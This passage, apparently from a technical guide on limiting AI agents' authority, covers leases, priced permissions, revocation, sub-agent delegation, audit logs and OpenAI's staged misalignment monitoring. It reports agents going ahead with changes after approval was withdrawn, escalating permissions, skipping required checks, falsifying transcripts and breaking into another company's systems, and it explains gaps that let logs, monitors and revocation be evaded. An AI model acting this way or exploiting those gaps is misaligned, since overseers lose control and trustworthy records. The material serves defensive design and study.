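3. The assistant finds the fault in the library and asks for write access there. The request falls outside the task's scope, so work pauses while a policy or a person decides.
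4. If the answer is yes, the assistant receives a lease, for example 20 minutes of write access to the library.
5. The lease expires, and the access ends without anyone having to remember to remove it.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares two ways to make a token revocable. The issuer can let every token expire after about five minutes and refuse to renew those it wants to revoke, or services can check each token online before accepting it. With expiry alone, an agent could keep using a withdrawn permission for up to about five minutes. Online checks add a network delay to each transaction, which the paper describes as acceptable in most cases.

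*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that designers chose today's revocation delays with people in mind. If revocation takes a minute, someone making one request a second can carry out 60 unauthorised operations in that time, while an agent making 100 requests a second could carry out 6,000.

### Elastic least privilege

A lease limits how long an agent holds a permission, but the agent can keep asking for more. In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which charges agents for authority. An agent holds its baseline for free and pays by the minute for anything else within its envelope, using a budget that refills over time. The issuer, the component that hands out credentials, sets and collects the charges.

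The cost of each lease is the product of three numbers:

cost per minute = s × h × w

As before, the weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a combination that the ceiling forbids:

s = 1/(1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the properties in the forbidden combination that the session will have acquired if the new permission is granted. Under the rule of two, that combination has three properties.

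| Forbidden properties in the session | φ | s | Cost of a read per minute | Cost of a write per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All three | 1 | Infinite | Refused | Refused |

The issuer checks the ceiling before it calculates any price, so an agent cannot obtain the third property, whatever its budget. The multiplier also applies to every lease the agent already holds, so the agent saves nothing by assembling a risky combination through many small requests.

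The last number, h, makes repeated requests more expensive. It starts at 1 and increases with each earlier request, including refused ones:

h = 1 + λ Σ 2^(−age/T)

In the worked example, λ is 0.25 and T is 30 minutes, so each earlier request adds a quarter at first and an eighth after 30 minutes. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. A lease lasts at most 60/w minutes, which is an hour for reading and 20 minutes for writing.

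Suppose the assistant fixes the build in A and has made no earlier requests. It has read public issues, so the session already has one forbidden property.

- **Minute 0:** It asks to read A's code, which costs 1.5 units a minute.
- **Minute 6:** It has found the fault and asks for write access. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so s rises to 3. The earlier request raises h for the new lease to about 1.22. The two leases together cost 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.
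- **Minute 12:** It pushes the fix and releases both leases, having spent about 93 units.

If the assistant had asked for both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, the total would have been 240 units, and the assistant would have held write access more than three times as long.

Authority returns to the baseline when a lease expires or the agent gives it up early. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every lease at once. If the envelope and ceiling allow a request but the budget is too small, the request goes to the owner, who can approve extra credit for that purpose only.

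In the simulated attack described earlier, the assistant requests one private repository after another, and the rate at which it uses its budget climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It gains access to eight repositories, but the budget cannot cover a ninth. The owner receives a single request, which grows to cover 22 private repositories even though the task is only to summarize issues. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the assistant loses access to all eight repositories.

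By then it has had between 11 and 18 minutes with each of them, plenty of time to copy code into its context. Only the ceiling keeps the code from leaving. Parkinson and colleagues accept this limitation. If misuse of an authority can't be undone, they advise putting that authority under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

What they prove is a bound on how much extra authority an agent can hold over time. If e is the total weight of its leases, b the budget at the start and r the refill rate, then between times t₀ and t₁:

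∫ e dt ≤ b + r(t₁ − t₀) + any extra credit from the owner

With a full budget and no extra credit, the limit for one hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, enough to read 15 additional repositories for the whole hour. If the session has two forbidden properties throughout, everything uses at least three times as much of the budget, so the limit falls to five repositories.

The bound holds even if the model ignores the prices or is under an attacker's control. However, it requires every route to a resource to pass through the issuer, and credentials to stop working on time. If revocation takes a few seconds to spread, the agent can exceed the bound in that time.

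Any metered budget would provide the same bound. The multipliers are meant to influence the agent's planning. The agent can see what each option would cost and what its unused leases are costing, so it has a reason to choose the narrower tool and release access early. Nobody has tested whether agents would respond this way. Parkinson and colleagues present the scheme as a proposal and note that an agent might ignore the prices or save its budget at the expense of the task. An attacker could also drain the budget to block legitimate work, or use the prices to work out which resources are sensitive.

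The idea was first proposed for controlling people's access to information. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested pricing access to classified documents in risk tokens. Researchers later proposed a market in these tokens, and then a system in which employees paid for their permissions from a budget. Employees were expected to spend carefully because those who ran out quickly were more likely to be audited. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so the issuer has to enforce the agent's budget. But an agent can compare prices before every action, which would tire a person.

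### When the user changes the instructions

A budget doesn't help when the user changes their mind. Suppose a user authorises an agent to book flights for two passengers, A and B, with a price limit for each, and then asks to move B's flight to Saturday. If the agent keeps all its old approvals, it may book the wrong flight for B. If it discards them all, it has to ask again about A, whose plans haven't changed.

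In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a graph to record what each approval depends on, including the user's instructions, facts from trusted sources, such as current fares, and values derived from both. For example, when B's date changes, the system invalidates B's chosen flight and everything that depends on it, but leaves A's booking unchanged.

Before the agent changes anything, the system checks the relevant part of the graph. It permits the action if nothing is missing and blocks it if the action breaks a business rule that the user can't override. Otherwise it performs what Wang and colleagues call a minimal repair, looking up only the missing fact or asking the user for only the missing approval. If the Saturday fare is $120 and B's limit is $100, it asks the user to raise B's limit.

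Some consequences of an action need their own approval. Paying a $348 fare with a non-refundable $500 certificate wastes $152, and a user who approved the payment may not have noticed the loss. The system therefore requires separate approval for the loss. Just before the action runs, it also checks that the facts and approvals have not changed.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, for 492 runs. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 runs. With the graph, this fell to eight runs, compared with between 41 and 45 for each of three other guard systems, including Progent. Agents using the graph completed at least as many tasks as those with only the prompt in five of the six combinations of model and domain.

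A second test changed permissions or facts just before a recorded action and let the system request up to four missing items. Reusing old approvals led to unsafe actions in 702 cases. When the system discarded every approval after a change, it took no unsafe actions but completed only 37.5% of cases, because it used up its four requests on things the user had already settled. With the graph, it completed 91.7% of cases, also without an unsafe action.

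In the airline and retail tests, a language model simulated the customer, two model reviewers judged safety, and a person settled their disagreements. The larger practical difficulty is that developers must specify the dependencies for every tool. If they forget to link a flight to its date, the old approval stays in force after the date changes.

### When approval lapses before an action completes

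An approval can also lapse after an agent reads it but before its action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives the example of an agent preparing to release software. The owner withdraws approval, but the deployment service checks only whether the software or its destination has changed. They haven't, so it releases the software and reports success.

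Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes by giving five models 18 tasks and altering their authority partway through. The instructions allowed an agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often each agent completed an unauthorised change when it received no signal, received a notice, or could query the current status.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
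|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a signal, the agents sometimes could not have discovered the change, so the first column doesn't measure only carelessness. But even when an ordinary read would have revealed the change, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 of 14 cases and Sonnet in 9. A status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

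Notices clearly help the stronger models, but an approval can lapse after an agent has read its last input. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check the approval in the same indivisible operation that makes the change. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet attempted 12 releases to production after the owner had silently withdrawn approval. All 12 went through when the service checked only the code's state, and none did when it also checked the approval. In 11 of 12 matching runs with the full check, the agents then released to a test environment that had its own approval, as instructed.

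The service must find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose one approval is still valid but covers version 7 of a support ticket, while another covers version 8 but has lapsed. A service that checked separately for a valid approval and for an approval of version 8 would find both, and would allow a change to version 8 that no valid approval covers.

If one service holds the approval and another makes the change, they can't check the approval and make the change in a single step. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact change. An unused reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval. Shortening the reservation reduces this risk but blocks more legitimate work. With 16 programs writing to separate targets, about 96% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and nearly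 all within a one-second reservation.

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories in which an agent product did something its approval didn't cover. In five, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

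OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Suppose an agent is sending customers an incorrect price notice through an outside mailing service. The agent has given the service 4,000 addresses and a token for fetching more from the customer database.

| Response | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The agent's own work | The service sends the 4,000 notices and uses its token to fetch more addresses |
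| Revoke the agent's credentials and the service's token | New access with those credentials | The service sends the 4,000 notices, and the agent may look for another way to finish |
| Do both and cancel the mailing | The agent's work, its access and any unsent notices | Customers still have the notices they received |

Revoking the sender's credential doesn't withdraw a request that a service has already accepted, so the mailing has to be cancelled separately, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains. Responders also have to find everything the credential was used to start. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a token may already have been used to create other tokens or start a job that no longer needs the original token. The paper's protocol treats such work as open or unknown until there is evidence that it has ended.

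The stop command itself can be unreliable. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build harnesses. Each had at least one set-up in which a tool completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. This typically happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which the cancellation did not interrupt.

Khan found a similar gap in approval pauses. If an agent proposes a refund and an email in the same step and only the refund needs approval, the user might expect the whole run to wait, but the email goes out while they are still deciding. This happened in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action, and in 215 of 1,200 test runs with real models in control. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, which avoids the problem.

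Khan puts a gate outside the framework. The gate holds each action until someone approves or denies it, and it rejects any action from a cancelled run. It blocked every failure Khan had measured, but it works only if all actions pass through it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) adds that a stop should withdraw any open approval requests, shut down helper agents and tell the model accurately what happened. It records one fault in which a stop closes an approval request and the model receives the message "denied, do not retry", as though the user had refused.

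### Passing authority to sub-agents

A report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), warns that sub-agents can keep running unseen after the main agent supervising them has stopped. It recommends that shutting down an agent also shut down all its sub-agents, that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the shutdown signal doesn't arrive, and that the platform cap how many can run at once.

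Sub-agents also need less authority than the agent that starts them. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that summarises a confidential contract and gives the formatting to a sub-agent. The main agent can read, transform and send the text, and delegate work. The formatter can only transform the text and send it to the user. If the contract contains a hidden instruction for the formatter to send the text to an outside address, the enforcement point blocks it because that address isn't on the formatter's list of allowed addresses.

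DelegateGuard applies the same rule at every handover:

sub-agent's authority ⊆ parent's authority

The rule covers the purpose of the work, the types of data, the operations and the destinations. Each handover also reduces the number of further handovers allowed. Revoking a grant cancels every grant made under it. This matters because a sub-agent waiting in a queue may start work after the user has cancelled the task. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five such cases, along with five in which a sub-agent sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while a fixed list of allowed destinations blocked none.

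Narrowing an agent's authority during a task can't correct an initial grant that was too broad. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to the initial grant for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. Narrowing also can't prevent leaks through a destination that is both permitted and public. In tests with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, DelegateGuard reduced leaks from 38 to 9 of 45 attacked runs, and all nine went through public code-review comments.

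Developers often have to build this narrowing themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found no built-in version in three common frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, restricts a token to one server but doesn't narrow it at each handover. In Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 possible actions with a copy of its parent's token, but an average of 1.5 with a narrowed one. The difference depends largely on how small they made each sub-task. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

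Revocation becomes harder as the delegation chain grows. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that rechecks every link each time an agent uses its token. But some tokens let an agent create a narrower copy offline, without telling the issuer. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* cites the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, as calling revocation across such chains "largely unsolved". Short expiry times at least limit how long a forgotten copy works.

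Under elastic least privilege, an agent could increase its budget by starting sub-agents if each one received its own. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make sub-agents share their parent's budget, but they do not settle how agents with different owners should divide a budget.

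## What to record and how alerts are handled

The people who revise an agent's limits rarely watch it work, so they depend on its log. Each record needs to show who started the task, which agent acted, what it attempted, the decision and the result, as well as the policy version and any approval. OpenAI's minimum list also includes a link to the company's other security logs.

### Two records

Suppose the GitHub assistant, while fixing the build, tries to change the shared library without permission, then tries again after the library's owner has granted a lease. The log might then contain these two records.

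| Field | Refused call | Completed call |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:04 | 10:09 |
| Started by | Maintainer of A | Maintainer of A |
| Agent and task | GitHub assistant, task 381: fix the failing build in A | GitHub assistant, task 381: fix the failing build in A |
| Policy version | 12 | 12 |
| Proposed action | Push a change to the library | Push a change to the library |
| Decision | Refused: repository outside the task | Allowed under a 20-minute lease |
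| Approval | None | Library's owner, 10:07, for one branch |
| Effect | None | One commit, changing two files |

A policy owner can use the record of the refused action to find the rule that stopped the assistant and to confirm that nothing changed. To tell whether the assistant needed the library or whether hostile text in an issue prompted the attempt, the owner needs to know what the assistant had read, which this record doesn't show. With the record of the completed action, an investigator can find out who authorised the change, check that it fell within the lease, and identify the commit to reverse if the change causes trouble. That record doesn't show whether the change was any good or whether the assistant ran the tests first.

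It is easy to forget to record the policy version. Without it, someone investigating a harmful call can't tell whether the policy in force that day had no rule against the call or had a rule that failed. In the first case someone needs to write the rule, and in the second the enforcement point probably needs fixing.

The record of an action's effect should come from the affected system, here GitHub, not the agent. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long policy documents, found that the agent's own account was the least reliable evidence in a run. Error messages are little more reliable. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a low-cost agent on simulated airline tasks, and 78% of the failures they observed left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

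The gateway, the harness and the affected system each record only some of these fields, so investigators need a shared identifier, such as the task number in the table, to link the records. They also need it because, as *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out, a workflow can pass every individual check and still break the policy as a whole.

### Blocked attempts, unauthorised effects and near misses

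The refused push to the library was a blocked attempt. If the enforcement point had let it through before the owner agreed, the push would have been a completed unauthorised effect, which someone might have to reverse. OpenAI's definition of an incident covers both because it includes any failure or misuse that could plausibly have caused an unauthorised effect. OpenAI bases severity on what changed, what is still active and whether other deployments are exposed.

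In a near miss, the outcome is acceptable but the agent skipped a required check. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, so the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. The database ends up correct if the customer told the truth, but the same shortcut would let a customer who lied make a cancellation the airline doesn't allow.

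Rabinovich and colleagues look for near misses in the log of a finished run:

1. Convert the airline's written policy into guard code, short programs that check whether a change is allowed.
2. Find each call that changed a booking, and replay its guard code with the same details.
3. Whenever the guard code looks something up, search the earlier part of the run for that look-up, or for another that would have supplied the same information.
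4. If there is none and the final outcome is correct, count a near miss.

So if r₁ to rₖ are the look-ups that could supply a required fact:

near miss = correct outcome, and none of r₁, …, rₖ before the change

They ran six models on 50 simulated airline tasks, four times each.

| Model | Near misses, share of all runs | Runs with a call to change a booking | Near misses, share of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
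| GPT-5-chat | 8.5% | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.0% | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.0% | 116 | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.0% | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.1% | 144 | 8.4% |

Qwen's low near-miss rate is misleading because a failed run can't count as a near miss. Qwen completed only about 78 of its 200 runs correctly, so many of the 144 runs in its row must have failed. Its near-miss rate among successful runs was at least 15%. Counting explicit violations would not have revealed the near misses, since GPT-5-chat had the lowest violation rate of the six models but the highest near-miss rate.

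The agents most often skipped the check that a new flight was available before moving a customer to it. They also tended to assume that the payment method on the original booking was still valid.

One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand to test the detector. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels perfectly, but with code written by GPT-5.1-Codex, more than half of the reported near misses were false. An organisation that copies the method should check its own detector against hand-labelled runs. The method also shows only that a look-up took place. *HANDBOOK.md* found that agents frequently run a required check and then act against its result, and this search would miss such cases if the outcome happened to be acceptable.

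The study used simulated customers and models that are no longer the newest. But a later paper, *PolicyGuide* (2026), also found the problem outside the airline tasks. Its rates are not comparable with those in the table because it counted calls instead of runs. With a plain agent, 25.4% of successful changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked a required look-up. On a set of retail tasks, the rate was 34.7% with a system that guided the agent through the whole workflow and 47.3% with one that guarded individual actions.

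Some skipped steps don't need an alert. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect outcome scores and found 723 violations. In 449 of them, Claude broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. In 11 cases, the agent did a sum itself instead of using the calculator as required, a violation more likely to cause harm one day. It would be sensible to page someone when an unauthorised action has taken effect, and to collect most near misses for periodic review.

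### What ordinary logs miss in long tasks

Most agent logs contain the model's prompts and its tool calls. According to Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, this leaves out much of what goes wrong in long tasks, because the harness also moves information around between those calls. They give several examples from other studies:

- **Compaction.** When the conversation gets too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. In one test, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. An instruction such as "don't touch the release branch" can simply disappear.
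- **Memory.** An agent may merge its notes from several sessions and lose track of who said what. A customer's claim that large refunds are fine can then look like company policy. Notes lost the limits on their authority in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system.
- **Rollback.** The harness may undo a failed attempt while the server running the model keeps the discarded text in its working memory. This changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases.

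Another study they cite replayed existing agent logs through a monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without these, the monitor wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record at every such transfer, including when the agent reads something new, saves a memory or hands work to a sub-agent. Each record has six parts:

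1. the type of transfer, its place in the run, the time and a fingerprint of the previous record
2. who or what acted, on whose responsibility, and under which lease or approval
3. the information that went in, with labels for its source and sensitivity
4. the information that came out, with the same labels
5. the checks that ran, their results, and the user's constraints still in force
6. for actions and rollbacks, the saved state of the files, conversation, memory and model server

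The second part includes a count of how many times the agent has used each approval. If the agent retries a payment after a crash, an investigator can use the count to see that one approval led to two payments.

They tested the format on 120 ordinary runs and 120 runs with deliberate faults, such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Ordinary runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
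|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace (OpenTelemetry) | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| New records, fixed checks only | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| New records, with model-based checks | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The new fields were designed to expose exactly these kinds of fault, so the near-perfect scores are not surprising. The test does not show how common the faults are in real work, and is more useful for showing which fields matter. Removing the links between inputs and outputs reduced the share of faulty runs traced to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the approval and server details instead reduced it to 65.0%.

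Records average 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers adds about half a megabyte, and writing each record typically takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Checking whether a summary still contains a paraphrased constraint takes more time and computation because it needs another call to a model. Shah and Kathrotia suggest recording actions and approvals first and adding the other transfers later.

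### Making records tamper-evident

An agent may have reasons to alter its own log. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a finding by the evaluator METR that agents in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined.

The usual protection is a hash chain like the one in Faramesh's log. The harness computes a short fingerprint of each record together with the fingerprint before it:

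fingerprintₙ = H(recordₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

H is a hash function, and its output, the record's fingerprint, changes completely if even one character of the input changes. If someone edits record 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in record 51. Deleting or reordering records in the middle of the chain also causes a mismatch.

The chain alone does not stop someone who can rewrite the whole log, because they can recompute every fingerprint after the edit. They can also delete the most recent records and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The harness therefore has to keep the log where the agent can't write to it. Publishing the latest fingerprint elsewhere at intervals also helps. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system called Agent Flight Recorder that can do this on a public ledger.

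None of this helps if the record was wrong or missing from the start. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the harness is sound and its operator is honest. They also acknowledge that an attacker could steer the agent to an unlogged route, or flood the harness with events.

### From a detector to a pause

Someone also has to notice the important records in time. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 alerts a day, far too many for people to read. If a slower, more careful reviewer then dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones, people receive about 108 alerts, eight of them real, and each stage has missed one dangerous action.

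OpenAI uses this kind of staged monitoring on its own research models. It expanded the system after agents in its research environment broke into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how an alert develops:

1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or part of a word that it produces at each step.
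2. If a classifier detects something concerning, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. They examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity.
4. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
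5. If those teams can't conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step requires a justification for continuing, so an unclear case should end in a pause. But the two 30-minute periods can add up to about an hour, and an agent making one tool call every ten seconds would make 360 calls in that time. This kind of monitoring therefore can't replace an enforcement point that blocks a call before it takes effect.

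In August the monitoring was compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. For the more capable Astra, it covered all use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference (running models, as opposed to training them), though the proportion varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitored, so the total cost is unclear.

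Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. OpenAI's figure is lower, which suggests that using the expensive investigators selectively saves a lot.

By 29 October, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four automated layers: the internal classifiers, a model that reviews flagged activity, an investigative agent and a fuller automated investigation. People respond after that. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, so most of the possible delay comes from deciding whether to act. The system also stops the output if Control Room itself fails.

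Written reasoning may help the investigators less in future. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how far they can control what they write. It concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The internal classifiers don't depend on written reasoning, but a company that rents a model from a provider usually can't inspect the model's internal activity, so it has to rely more on logs of actions.

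OpenAI advises such companies to decide beforehand who responds to an alert, how to stop the agent and what has to happen before it restarts. It recommends practising for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Automated responses should be limited to containment steps that someone has approved in advance, and people should decide ambiguous or serious cases.

### Keeping prompts and content

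A log that contains every prompt and tool result is also a copy of everything the agent has read. If the agent handles medical records, the log will contain them too, and people who aren't allowed to open the originals may be able to read them there. Sending the log to another model for review creates another opportunity for a leak.

OpenAI's enterprise guide argues that useful evidence doesn't require collecting everything, and recommends keeping references and details of each decision while minimising or redacting private content. For the refused push to the library, the fields in the earlier table would be enough to identify the rule that blocked it, without recording any code.

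Some questions depend on content, though. In the "clean up the PR" case, the user's exact words determine whether the agent had permission to force-push, so a record that contains only "user request received" would be useless in that dispute.

Shah and Kathrotia propose splitting the log. The main record contains identifiers, labels and fingerprints, and the full text goes into an encrypted or access-controlled store that investigators open only when they need it. They recommend keyed fingerprints for fixed identifiers. With ordinary fingerprints, someone could compute the fingerprint of every possible employee number and look for a match, but computing a keyed fingerprint also requires a secret.

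Even with a split log, the organisation must decide how long to keep the text. If part of a conversation has gone into an agent's long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia want the organisation to keep that part for as long as the memory exists, so that investigators can trace the memory's source. That could conflict with a promise to delete users' conversations after 30 days, unless the organisation deletes the memory too. Screenshots are harder to handle, because a fingerprint can't show an investigator what was on the screen. A long run can produce hundreds of megabytes of them or more, and they may include other people's messages. Cropping them or blurring personal details before storage reduces both problems, but may remove something an investigator later needs.

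## Revising limits from usage, refusals and incidents

A policy owner can find reasons in the logs to change a limit. Permissions that an agent never uses suggest a narrower policy, recurring legitimate requests suggest a wider baseline, and incidents or near misses suggest a new rule.

Wrongly removing access and wrongly granting it have different consequences. At Uber, about 10% of manual changes to access policies remove a grant, and a wrong removal can cause an outage. Many of the other changes could grant more access than their authors intended. Users tend to report an outage quickly, but nobody may notice excess access until someone misuses it.

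### Unused permissions

An agent that hasn't used a permission for months probably doesn't need to hold it all the time. Under elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues propose an audit that would list the baseline permissions that went unused over a review period, so that the agent's owner can consider removing them. The GitHub assistant's baseline, for example, lets it read the issues in repositories A and D. If every task for three months concerned A, the audit would list access to D for removal.

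The usual error is to remove something the agent needs only rarely. Suppose it needs a certain permission once a year on average, at random times. The chance that a 90-day log contains no use of that permission is:

e^(−90/365) ≈ 78%

Even a full year's log would miss it 37% of the time. A careless change can also disrupt something in constant use. At Uber, an owner accidentally changed the policy on a critical gateway, and Uber Eats customers could no longer modify their orders.

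The agent's owner should approve removals because they are the person most likely to know about an annual job that still needs the permission. The security team has less to check, since removing a permission cannot create a forbidden combination. The owner can also reduce the harm from a mistaken removal by moving the permission from the baseline to the envelope, so that the agent can still lease it when the job runs.

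### Mining a policy from logs

Policy mining derives a whole policy from past use. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a commercial tool that analyses up to 90 days of an account's activity and drafts a policy containing the permissions the account used. An administrator then reviews the draft, adds missing actions, limits it to particular resources and attaches it to the account.

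The draft leaves out individual operations on stored data. It also never includes permission to hand a role to another service, because the logs don't track that. The tool analyses denied actions as well as allowed ones, so the administrator should check that the draft doesn't grant something the old policy rightly denied.

Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, set out how an algorithm can produce general rules from such records. It takes one logged use as a seed, writes a rule that covers it, and tries to generalise the rule to cover other uses. If Ana and Ben have each read tasks in their own projects, the algorithm may replace both entries with "people can read tasks in projects they work on". It then merges and simplifies the rules and keeps the best ones. In simplified form, it scores a policy like this, with lower scores being better:

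score = size of the policy + w₁ × unused permissions it grants + w₂ × share of logged uses it refuses

The person running the algorithm chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. The algorithm has to grant some permissions that nobody has used, because a log shows only the minimum that people are entitled to do. It may also refuse some logged uses, because the log may contain misuse.

The last term depends on frequency, so refusing an action that accounts for one log entry in a thousand adds almost no penalty. This lets the algorithm discard a rare misuse, but it could also discard a rare legitimate action, such as restoring a backup. Frequent misuse, however, looks like a genuine need. Several of the models that Yang and colleagues tested turned to a more powerful tool when an ordinary one failed. A policy mined from those agents' logs would probably allow the more powerful tool as part of the job.

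More log data improves mined policies only up to a point. In experiments reported in *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), the sparsest logs contained barely 7% of all possible requests, and policies mined from them correctly authorised at least 40% of future requests, and in some cases 80%. The paper presents miners as tools to help administrators, not replace them. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) repeats an earlier conclusion that no mining algorithm produces a completely accurate policy, so a person has to revise the result.

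A miner for agents can learn from the order of calls and the source of each value in them, as well as from a list of permissions. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) describes a system that records both. For example, an email agent behaves normally when it reads a message and then forwards it, but if it deletes a message after forwarding it, an attacker may be trying to hide the evidence. The system checks unclear cases against known values from trusted sources, then sends them to a separate model. On two benchmarks, it blocked 94.3% of the injections that would have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs.

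Those limits come from earlier runs known to be legitimate. A new agent has no such runs, and someone has to remove the misuse from an older agent's history before the system learns from it.

### Repeated requests

The second signal is an agent repeatedly requesting the same extra permission and receiving it for good reasons. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the audit flag a permission as a candidate for the baseline if the agent leased it in at least θ of its last n tasks. For example, with θ = 8 and n = 10, the audit would flag write access to A if the GitHub assistant had leased it for build fixes in eight of its last ten tasks.

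Counting tasks is safer than counting requests, because an agent that is stuck or under an attacker's control may make the same request 50 times in an hour within one task. The owner should count refusals by task too, because a limit that blocks legitimate work in many separate tasks is probably too tight.

The typical mistake here is to assume that access is safe because the assistant needs it. The assistant needs write access for build fixes, but if the baseline included it, every session would start with that access, including those that only summarise strangers' issues. Each session would then begin with untrusted input and a way to change things, which are two of the three properties that the rule of two forbids combining. The larger baseline would therefore prevent the assistant from reading private code, even in a task that changes nothing, because doing so would add the third property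 and exceed the ceiling.

A smaller revision would be to approve the lease automatically whenever the user asks for a build fix. This saves the owner from repeated requests, and the access still expires.

The owner decides whether to widen the baseline, but Parkinson and colleagues also require the new baseline to stay within the ceiling and to satisfy a separate policy on standing authority, which can forbid an agent from permanently holding permissions it may hold briefly. They also warn that individually reasonable additions can accumulate into excessive access. An owner can guard against this by reviewing the latest addition and also comparing the whole proposed baseline with last year's.

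OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate" for any increase in an agent's reach. Before approving the increase, the security team documents how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. The team also confirms that monitoring and recovery would still work afterward.

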